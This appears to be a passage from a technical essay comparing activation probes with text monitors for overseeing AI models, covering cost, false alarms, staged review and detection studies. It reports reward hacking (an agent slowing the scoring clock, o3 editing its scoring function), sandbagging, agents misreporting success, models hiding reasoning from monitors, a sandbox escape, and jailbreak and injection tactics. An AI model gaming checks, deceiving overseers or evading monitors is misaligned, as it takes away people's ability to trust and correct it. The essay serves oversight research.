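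Undercurrent rebuilds the assignment of rows to requests at every pass from the scheduler's records, which list the requests in row order, how many tokens each already has, and how many it gets in this pass. Suppose request A has 40 tokens and gets one more, request B is new and gets the first three tokens of its prompt, and request C has 7 tokens and gets one more. Counting from zero, row 0 is token 40 of A, rows 1 to 3 are tokens 0 to 2 of B, and row 4 is token 7 of C. If A then finishes, row 0 belongs to B in the next pass. Software that assumed fixed rows would credit B's score to A, and the operator might then block or investigate the wrong customer. If Undercurrent finds an unrecognised request in the records, it raises an error instead of guessing.

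Stopping a request also takes longer in a shared batch. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, schedules a whole pass before it checks for cancelled requests, so Khatri expects at least one extra token after the alert and a few under heavy load. That is harmless in most text, but it could matter if the extra token completes a command that runs immediately. Waiting for a probe is worse because a 250-millisecond wait triggered by one customer's request delays every other request in the batch by 250 milliseconds too. When many requests run together, the library's documentation recommends asynchronous probes, or inline probes without a timed wait.

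An integration can also fail less noticeably, by giving the probe the wrong numbers. In models of the Llama family, vLLM postpones one addition at the end of each layer, so code that simply copies the layer's output gets only part of it. The probe would still produce scores, but they would mean little. Undercurrent does the addition itself. To check this, Khatri ran tiny models with random weights under vLLM and under a simpler engine, and the activations agreed to within 0.1%.

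### Overhead

Khatri measured speed only for GPT-2 on a laptop CPU. With up to eight probes attached, the model ran within 7% of its speed without them. Some runs with probes were faster than the run without, so the differences were mostly noise, and Khatri claims no overhead figure from them. When Khatri timed the probes directly, eight inline probes, each a small neural network, added 1.28 milliseconds to a token that took about 47 milliseconds, or 2.7%.

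This percentage would not apply to a production system, because graphics processors (GPUs) generate tokens much faster and the same work takes up a larger share of each pass. If a pass took 10 milliseconds and the probes still needed 1.28, the share would be about 13%. Khatri has not run the GPU benchmark and makes no claim about the result. The vLLM version may add further delay because it works only with CUDA graphs switched off. This GPU optimisation replays a recorded sequence of operations, and the replay bypasses the code that copies the activations.

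This overhead probably reflects the use of an early general-purpose library more than the probes themselves. Alfano and colleagues found that the Iris Cyber Probe reduced throughput by only about 0.6% in the software that serves Beam. That figure is more relevant to a company that builds a probe into its own serving system. Undercurrent is closer to what a hospital with an open-weight model could install, but its vLLM version is still experimental. Khatri has validated it only with a single worker process, while the largest models are usually split across many GPUs.

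### The price of a score and the price of a probe

Computing one probe score takes very little arithmetic. A neural network needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the Iris probe, with 350,000 parameters, needs about 700,000 operations per token. A text monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, or some 23,000 times as many.

The cost difference becomes substantial for a large provider. Goodfire's post on reward hacking mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If each transcript had only 2,000 tokens, having a language model read them all once at an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens would cost about $480,000. Goodfire calls using a second language model as a judge "slow and prohibitively expensive", but it sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The cost also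 depends heavily on which text monitor an operator picks and how much of the traffic it reads. For example, a cascade sends only suspicious cases to the expensive monitor.

The probe's price advantage also depends on running it live. To score an old transcript, the operator has to recompute the model's activations, which for a very large model could cost more than running a small text monitor on the same transcript. An operator who expects to search past traffic should therefore save the scores when the probe first computes them.

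Most of the other costs come before the monitor produces its first score. Someone has to build and maintain the connection to the serving engine. Undercurrent has about 10,800 lines of code and 13,600 lines of tests, and it supports only one minor version of vLLM, so upgrading the engine may require more work. Collecting activations also takes engineering. The activations Goodfire collected from Kimi K2 Thinking took up about 33 terabytes after compression, and collecting them at a naive rate of 100 tokens per second would have taken about a year.

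Labelling the training data for a probe can take very little work or a great deal. Khatri trained a toxicity probe for GPT-2 in about four minutes on a laptop, using 1,400 comments that already had labels. The Iris probe needed about a million labelled chunks. Running inline, Khatri's probe scored one insulting prompt at 0.991 and ended the request after a single token. Khatri presents this as a test of the software and warns against using the probe as a toxicity detector.

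### A new model version

An operator may need to retrain a probe after updating a model, not just after replacing it. Khatri warns that probes can get worse on a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and on new prompt templates. The warning doesn't include a measurement of how much accuracy a probe would lose after a small update. An old probe may still work after light fine-tuning, but the operator can't know this without testing it.

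The labels describe text, so they remain usable after a model update, but the operator has to collect new activations, retrain the probe, reset the threshold and test the result. The computing may be cheap. One pass over the 2.1 billion tokens behind the Iris probe would cost about $2,100, assuming a price of one dollar per million tokens. Staff time is likely to cost more, because somebody has to examine the errors and decide whether the probe is good enough. A provider that ran ten probes on each of three models and updated every model monthly would have to do this 360 times a year. Features are harder to replace, because a newly trained autoencoder learns new directions and people would probably have to work out again what they represent.

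Text monitors don't need this retraining. A classifier that recognises ransomware doesn't depend on which model wrote the code, so it can cover a new model on launch day, or several models at once. The operator should still test it on the new model, which may write in a different style or write out less of its reasoning.

A probe's dependence on one model version causes the most trouble during an incident. If the operator fine-tunes the model to stop the harmful behaviour, this may also weaken the probe needed to check whether the fine-tuning worked. Similarly, when OpenAI returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, any probe trained only for the withdrawn version might not have been reliable on the restored one. An operator can prepare by storing each model version with its probes and thresholds, and by delaying a launch until the new probes pass their tests.

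### When speed matters

Speed matters most when an agent is about to do something irreversible, such as deleting data, sending money or publishing a password. A slow monitor can still work if the system holds the action until the check finishes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most actions run freely inside a sandbox, but a separate agent must first approve any action that would cross the sandbox's boundary, for instance by contacting the network.

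In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewing agent examined the other 720. It rejected 7, and Codex then found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. If each review took 3 seconds, as in the timeline above, reviews would add an average of about 0.2 seconds per action. By April 2026 this mode accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app, so the company evidently finds it affordable to use a language model as a reviewer when only 7% of actions need review.

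However, this arrangement depends on the sandbox. A harmful action inside it gets no review, and neither does one that escapes through an unknown flaw, as happened in July 2026. A live probe can cover every token inside and outside the sandbox. Its speed also helps when the text is the harm. A user receiving instructions for making a nerve agent learns something from each sentence, and the operator can't retract what the user has already read.

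When people have to respond to an alert, a few seconds rarely matter. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to judge a top-priority alert, so they would gain little from getting it in 20 milliseconds instead of 10 seconds. In the July breach, even a monitor that took hours could have helped. OpenAI's report, as Henry quotes it, states that the company's current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is OpenAI's judgement in hindsight, but it suggests that the lack of a running monitor mattered far more than the speed of any particular type of monitor.

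Money and reading capacity limit an investigation conducted weeks later. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR's investigators used language models to read the transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. This cost about $400,000, and the investigators had to ask OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million tokens per minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. METR could have used saved probe scores to choose which passages to read first if OpenAI had been running a suitable probe at the time. Without access to the main model, METR could not have computed the scores afterwards.

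## What activation monitors catch that text monitors miss, and the reverse

The main argument for reading activations is that a model may represent something it never writes down, so a text monitor can sometimes miss trouble rather than just find it a few seconds later than a probe. For example, a coding agent that cannot get a program to pass its tests might edit the tests until they pass and describe the change as "cleaned up test suite". A text monitor reads the edit and the description, but both could also come from an honest cleanup. To choose that edit, the model probably had to compute that it would satisfy the tests without fixing the program, and that computation may have left a trace in the activations.

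A probe can use the trace a property leaves in the activations only if the model represents that property in a form simple enough for a small classifier to detect. The probe must also respond to the property itself rather than to something that accompanied it in the training examples, such as any mention of tests. It must still work on tasks unlike those in training.

An experiment can test this argument only if its labels come from a source other than the text the text monitor reads. When a language model labels conversations by reading them, as in the Iris study, any harm it labels can be found in the text. A probe trained on those labels may be cheaper or faster than a text monitor, but its success can't show that the activations contain anything the text doesn't.

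### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations, such as requests for medical advice, that could have serious real-world consequences. A high-stakes conversation is not necessarily harmful, so an operator would use such a probe to decide which conversations to examine more closely.

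GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. Its first examples relied on telltale words, so the researchers had it invent situations before writing messages about them in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label with confidence. The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

The researchers then tested the probes on six outside datasets, five of them natural, including medical records, mental health discussions and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too, and human reviewers agreed with 86.7% of the labels in a sample. The researchers dropped ambiguous cases, which makes the test easier than real traffic.

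The best probes for detecting high-stakes conversations averaged an AUC above 0.91. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With about a millionth of the computation, the probes roughly matched language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, some prompted and others fine-tuned on the same synthetic examples. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations the probe read, caught 55% when prompted. The information was evidently in the model, but prompting the model extracted more of it than the probe did.

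Adding 32 examples from the target setting to the training data raised the probe's average AUC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples, it passed 0.97, higher than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison favours the probe because the prompted model had no examples to learn from, but an operator can often label 256 conversations in a day or two.

Despite the filtering, the probe still responded to correlates of high stakes. In their summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues report that it rated "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, presumably because of the word "emergency". Jokes about serious subjects lowered its scores, and serious content in the middle of a harmless conversation also caused errors. These errors differed from those of the text monitors. Averaging the probe's scores with those of a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter language model gave better results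 than either alone, even though the language model did worse than the probe.

### Predicting an unsafe answer

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) comes closer to testing for an unwritten signal, because its labels came from what the model did next. The researchers gave harmful requests from three public benchmarks to open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut off the written reasoning after each sentence and had the model answer from there. The benchmark's own classifier then labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and a monitor had to predict that label from the request and the reasoning alone.

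The model's reasoning was often misleading. In one example, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not answer, then answered. The probe read a single activation, taken from the last layer at the end of the latest sentence and compressed to 50 numbers.

Chan and colleagues compare the monitors by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

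A monitor with 60% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of about 69%. Here the monitors had to find the safe answers, which were in the minority. The text monitors in the table were the benchmarks' classifiers applied to the reasoning, a small classifier fine-tuned on labelled reasoning, and GPT-4.1-nano.

| Model | Benchmark | Probe F1 | Best text monitor F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | StrongReject | 69.1% | 52.1% |
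| s1.1-7B | SORRY-Bench | 71.1% | 52.0% |
| s1.1-7B | HarmBench | 73.7% | 65.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | StrongReject | 56.3% | 44.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | StrongReject | 58.0% | 52.4% |

In a smaller test with 100 training examples and 60 test cases, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who had studied the 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had not, and interviews suggested that they had relied on surface cues such as the length of the reasoning.

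The probe's advantage is less clear on the two R1 models. Measured by precision and recall across all thresholds, a text classifier that read the reasoning paragraph by paragraph roughly matched the probe on one of them (53.2% against 52.7%) and beat it on the other (61.1% against 54.2%). Some of the probe's advantage may also come from learning the monitored model's habits during training, while GPT-4.1 had at most 100 examples in its prompt to learn them from.

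Still, the activations do seem to contain information about the coming answer that readers of the reasoning couldn't find. This mainly gives an operator more time. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict whether an answer up to 50 sentences later would be safe, so the operator could stop the model before it wrote the answer. An output classifier could also judge the answer, which is how the researchers got their labels, but it would have to wait until the answer was written. The models tested had lost much of their caution when their developers fine-tuned them on maths and science, and up to 75% of the labelled answers were unsafe. A commercial model that refuses nearly all such requests would supply far fewer unsafe answers to train a probe on.

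### Reward hacking

If a model is told to solve a task itself but copies a known solution from memory, the finished code may be flawless and show no sign of the copying. Goodfire counts this as reward hacking, along with reasoning about hidden tests and recognising that the task is an evaluation. It tested three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark.

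To find an internal signal, Goodfire used simple synthetic examples of code and a method called difference in means:

direction = average activation with the property − average activation without it

The subtraction cancels out whatever the two sets of examples share, such as the programming language. The resulting direction reflects whether the code cheats, along with any other difference between the two sets.

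Goodfire checked its finding by searching internet text for the passages that activated the direction most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another described a system for converting aerial photographs into maps that cheated by using a nearly invisible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither passage is code, so the direction appears to represent something like gaming a measure, and this is good evidence that it isn't a narrow correlate. That breadth is also a likely source of false alarms, because a direction that responds to a discussion of cheating might also respond to an agent that considers a shortcut and rejects it, or to a user who asks about exam fraud.

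Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed, and that the probes worked well on data beyond what they were trained on. The missed cases may include copying from memory, which requires no written step, but are unlikely to include reasoning about hidden tests, which a text monitor can read. How much the probes add therefore depends on the mix of hacks, and on having some way to confirm that a run was a hack when its text shows no sign of one. Where 96% of runs are hacks, a monitor that flagged every run would have 96% precision, so an operator would need separate tests on honest work to learn the false positive rate.

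### Scores on unfamiliar datasets

Max Fomin of the security company Zenity ran the most direct test of whether a probe's signal holds on new data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material an agent will process, such as an email. A linear probe read one activation from Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message, before the model answered.

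When Fomin trained and tested the probe on different prompts from the same datasets, its AUC was 0.996. When he tested it on each dataset in turn after training it on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. On three other models it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The drop was larger than average on some datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed dataset of attacks and harmless prompts, and from 99.2% to 82.6% on ordinary company emails, where about one email in six caused a false alarm.

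Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by learning which dataset a prompt came from. For example, all emails from one company were harmless, and all prompts in the format of a certain password game were attacks. A separate classifier trained on the activations identified the dataset 89.1% of the time, and 96.6% of the time when it used sparse autoencoder features.

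To find features that depend on such shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, w, with its weight when one dataset is missing, w₍₋ᵢ₎:

retention = the lowest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w over all the held-out datasets

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 in the full classifier, 0.7 without the emails and 0.02 without the password game. Its retention is 0.02 / 0.8, or 2.5%, so nearly all of its apparent value came from the password game. Counting features with retention below 50% as shortcuts, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% were on Gemma-3-27B.

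Removing the shortcut features from the classifier barely changed its AUC, because other features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the drop. He also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight and removing the directions that identify a dataset, but none came close to closing the gap. Removing those directions made the probe worse, which suggests that they overlap with the ones that indicate an attack.

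A text classifier trained on the same datasets could also learn that emails are harmless, so this problem is not specific to activations. Fomin always tested the probe on datasets held out of its training, and compared it with two of Meta's ready-made text classifiers and with Llama-3.1-8B prompted to judge each input. The table shows the share of prompts that each monitor flagged, with a strict threshold for the probe.

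| Type of prompt | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 97.4% | 36.7% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreak | 28.9% | 48.5% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Injection in emails, code or tables | 27.4% | 37.3% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Injection in a tool's result | Not applicable | Not applicable | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Attempt to extract a secret | 15.2% | 100.0% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
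| Harmless prompt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard was far better than the probe at plain harmful requests, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The probe's clearest advantage was on injections, where the prompted model did poorly even though the probe was reading that same model's activations. McKenzie and colleagues found the reverse with a larger model and a different task, so neither probing nor prompting is always better. The probe's high score on tool results comes from a single dataset. With a lower threshold, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of those attacks, while one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

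A builder's test score therefore usually overstates how well a probe will catch a new type of attack, and many incidents involve new types of attack. An operator can estimate the drop before launch by holding out whole sources of data from training. Fomin's test doesn't cover the separate problem of attackers who adapt to the probe.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

Operators would have less need for probes if models wrote down everything that mattered, because a text monitor could read it. For a time, the evidence was fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found, across 24 test environments, that most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned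 at greater length were easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement learning runs had not made models materially harder to monitor. There were exceptions, including very low scores on one test of whether a monitor could detect sycophancy from the reasoning.

By September 2026, OpenAI had reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models. The 2025 joint paper on written reasoning had asked developers to measure and report such changes. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice calls for developers to report them to the AI Office.

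In November, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. They studied how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains, and they call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. The first ability improves when the base model, meaning the model before any later training, gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the reasoning.

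A fairly simple explanation for the link with prediction is that a larger model does more computation for each token, so it can solve more of a problem in its activations before it needs to write anything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. If those reports are correct, developers are weakening text monitoring by pursuing the improvements they want.

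In an external study by the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing any steps, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models were told to behave this way in the tests, and the institute gave no figure for how often they do so in ordinary use.

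Training can also make a model stop mentioning a behaviour in its written reasoning without stopping the behaviour. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run in which training had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

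Computation that no longer shows up in the text still has to happen somewhere in the model, which strengthens the case for reading activations. But probes may not keep working. A language model that labels their training transcripts is likely to miss misbehaviour that the text doesn't show. A probe trained on activations from a model that writes "I'll just hard-code the answer" may also be responding to those words, so it may fail when the model stops writing them.

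*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an experiment in which extra training was meant to make a model's written reasoning more informative. Afterwards, both text monitors and a linear probe were better at predicting from partial reasoning whether the model's answer would be safe, on all three benchmarks tested. If training can improve both, some of the changes that make reasoning less informative might also weaken probes. Operators shouldn't assume that activations will provide an independent backup until someone has tested probes on models that reason silently.

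### What text monitors do better

Text monitors can apply a written policy whether or not the monitored model's reasoning is candid. Suppose a shop allows its help-desk agent to refund up to £100, or more if a manager has approved it in the conversation. A prompted language model can apply this rule as soon as someone writes it down, and changing the limit to £50 only requires editing one number. A probe would need labelled examples of permitted and forbidden refunds. Even then, it may not be able to tell a £90 refund from a £110 one unless the monitored model keeps track of the limit in its activations.

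A text monitor can also compare what a model reports with what happened. If an agent tells the user that all the tests passed but the tool log records three failures, the monitor can detect the contradiction from the text. A deception probe might catch the false report if the agent was lying, but not if the agent had misread the log and represented its report as true. Activations are evidence about what the model represents, which can be wrong, and many faults are honest mistakes of this kind.

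When an alert reaches a reviewer, a text monitor can quote the sentence that broke the rule and name the rule. This explanation may not describe how the monitor reached its verdict, but the reviewer can check it against the transcript in about a minute. Lists of the features that most influenced an activation monitor's verdict can be unreliable. When Fomin reduced the weight of shortcut features, the top 20 changed for 98.1% of the prompts he examined. Nobody has yet tested whether people find his corrected lists more useful.

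Prompted text monitors can cover a new category of harm without training, which is useful on the first day of an incident, but they still need testing. Fomin tried four ways of asking Llama-3.1-8B whether a prompt contained an indirect injection. The share of attacks it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and the wording that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. Each wording gave one fixed balance between missed attacks and false alarms, whereas a builder can adjust that balance in a probe by moving its threshold in small steps.

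Investigators can also question the model after the event. OpenAI's 2025 study kept the original prompt, reasoning and answer in place and asked follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This improved monitoring, particularly for models that had done little reasoning the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor could read only the follow-up answers, so the models disclosed less in their answers than in their reasoning. Tillman and Mossing do the equivalent with probes, asking a question and then reading the activations that follow. An operator who has kept the transcript and the model version could try both methods.

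## Triage, false alarms and staged review

Serious misuse is far rarer in ordinary traffic than in most of the tests described so far, and when it is rare enough, even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms.

### One day of alerts

In a hypothetical deployment, a model handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. A probe with 93% recall flags 93 of the harmful exchanges and misses 7. At a 5% false positive rate, it also flags about 500,000 harmless ones. In this example, a reviewer needs ten minutes to judge an alert and works eight hours a day.

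| Setup | True alerts | False alarms | Precision | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at 5% false positives | 93 | 500,000 | 0.02% | 10,400 |
| Probe at 0.1% false positives | 93 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 210 |
| Probe at 0.1%, then a reviewing model | 84 | 100 | 46% | 4 |

The last row adds a language model that reads every alert from the probe and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. It reads about 10,000 exchanges a day instead of 10 million. The table holds the probe's recall at 93% to keep the arithmetic simple, but a stricter threshold would normally lower recall, as it did for the Iris probe.

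Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, explain why two stages do so much better than one. Their subject is AI agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses, but the reasoning applies to any rare event. A monitor's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false positive rate, and two independent stages multiply their likelihood ratios:

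odds that an alert is real = (100 / 9,999,900) × (0.93 / 0.001) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 0.84

That is 84 true alerts for every 100 false ones. By the same formula, halving the probe's false positive rate would double these odds, while raising its recall from 93% to 100% would improve them by less than a tenth.

Some incidents are much more common than one in 100,000. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them and evading monitoring in about 2%. At that rate, a probe with 93% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of about 28% without a second stage. An operator may therefore need a cascade for rare misuse but manage with a single monitor for an agent's everyday misconduct.

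### When both stages make the same mistakes

The multiplication is valid only if the two stages err independently. Noumi and colleagues warn that if the stages' errors correlate, the cascade can do no better than a single stage.

The weak point in the example is the reviewing model's 1% false positive rate. A rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't apply to the probe's alerts, because the harmless exchanges that a probe flags are unusual, such as a student's questions about malware. In the Gemini study, Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a text monitor flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.1% of harmless questions about security. If the reviewing model kept 14% of the 10,000 false alarms, 1,400 would remain alongside the 84 true alerts. Precision would fall below 6%, and the operator would need about 31 people instead of 4.

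The cascade loses fewer attacks if the reviewing model misses mostly the same ones as the probe, because it will then discard few of the 93 true alerts. But no reviewer can catch an attack that the probe did not pass on.

If a probe is trained on a language model's verdicts and the same model then reviews the probe's alerts, their errors are likely to be correlated. The operator can check for this by having people label a sample of the probe's alerts and measuring the reviewing model's errors on them. A probe and a language model may still be a better pair than two language models, since McKenzie and colleagues found that the two kinds of monitor made different errors.

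A reviewing model can also believe the transcript too readily. In its report on the July breach, which Hall and Thompson quote, METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In an incident like the 2025 espionage campaign, a reviewer with this tendency might believe the attackers' claim that they were running defensive tests, as the model they deceived did.

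Some reviews produce no verdict. When Hall and Thompson asked Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 to classify agent logs, both models refused. Noumi and colleagues describe a similar problem in automated attack tests. Software that records an unscorable answer as a failed attack biases the results, especially for the most evasive and most severe answers. An operator should send refusals and timeouts to a person instead of counting them as harmless.

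### Google DeepMind's probes and cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They used prepared prompts rather than live incidents, although the work informed the probes that Google runs in Gemini. The monitors read only the user's input, not the model's answer.

The researchers' main problem was long inputs. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several codebases, and an attacker can put one harmful request anywhere among them. Nearly all of the 3,175 training prompts were short. To test long inputs, the researchers surrounded harmful and harmless requests with code from public repositories until most prompts were near the maximum length.

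| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
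| Attention within windows (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (text) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The linear and attention probes missed most of the long attacks because they average over the whole input. MultiMax instead has several heads, each with its own learned weights, and adds up the highest score that each head gives to any single token:

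score = max over tokens (head 1) + max over tokens (head 2) + …

MultiMax missed almost none of the long attacks, but it flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. A million tokens of harmless code will often include a few that score high by chance. The selected probe uses attention within windows of ten tokens, as a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum.

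AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, produced another good probe design. A language model in the system repeatedly rewrites a program, and the system builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 designs and arrived at using maxima on its own. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest values across the tokens.

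Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the run that did best on validation data. The selected probe and AlphaEvolve's design reliably beat the linear and ordinary attention probes, but the study found no reliable difference between those first two.

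The tests included several distribution shifts besides length. For example, the ordinary prompts used in training came from one Google product and those in the test came from another. No monitor was best on every test, so an operator has to decide which inputs matter most. At the selected probe's 0.7% false positive rate on ordinary prompts, the illustrative operator would get 70,000 false alarms a day, too many for people to review.

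In the cascade, the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. At the best setting, Flash read 8% of the prompts according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. A cascade that cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. Sending more prompts to Flash than at the best setting made the results worse, presumably because Flash overruled correct classifications by the probe. The larger and more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash.

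The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The error bars for most settings overlap, and the researchers chose the best setting using the test data, which slightly inflates its measured accuracy. Where attacks are very rare, operators should also be careful with the upper threshold, because nobody checks the alerts above it and most of them could be false.

Neither the probes nor the language models caught all the jailbreaks. The published jailbreaks in the table are known tricks, such as adding a particular string to the end of a harmful prompt, and every practical monitor missed more than 2% of them. For the rewritten attacks, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each request in a story. To exclude rewrites that had made the request harmless, they counted an attack as successful only if another model judged Gemini's answer at least as harmful as the answer that a version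 without safety training gave to the original request. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks despite its low overall error, and Flash missed 21%.

### Language models as auditors

An operator with enough money could skip the probe and have a language model read everything, but two studies of agent transcripts show that false alarms would still be a problem.

METR (2025) released MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People labeled a quarter of them for behaviors including reward hacking and sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability. METR used prompted language models as monitors and accepted a 5% false positive rate because that was about what its staff could review during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the agents' written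 reasoning from the monitors made little difference for reward hacking but made sandbagging harder to detect.

Some of the missed cases were obvious. One agent, asked to make a program faster, changed the clock so that the scoring software would measure a thousandth of the real time, and called this a "performance trick" in a comment. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, scored the transcript 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

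Hall and Thompson repeated the tests in October 2026 with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and added examples of risky agent behaviour from real use. At the same 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work to pass every answer.

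But Hall and Thompson also found that trying to catch more of the real problems left them with more false alarms to review. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, the auditors would raise 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. Many security teams would welcome that precision. But if only one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, a text auditor with a 5% false positive rate would produce half a million false alarms a day, the same number as the probe.

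The sandbagging results may also be too optimistic. METR's monitors and those of Hall and Thompson mostly had to find sandbagging that researchers had instructed a model to do, and METR notes that these examples are often obvious.

Training can make an auditor's false alarms worse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and look for hidden misbehaviour. With simple rewards for finding problems, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. They fixed this by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models with no hidden misbehaviour, which made up half of the training in the best version. An operator that trains its own reviewing model probably needs a similar share of harmless alerts in the training data.

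Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The estimate works because an operator can correct for known error rates:

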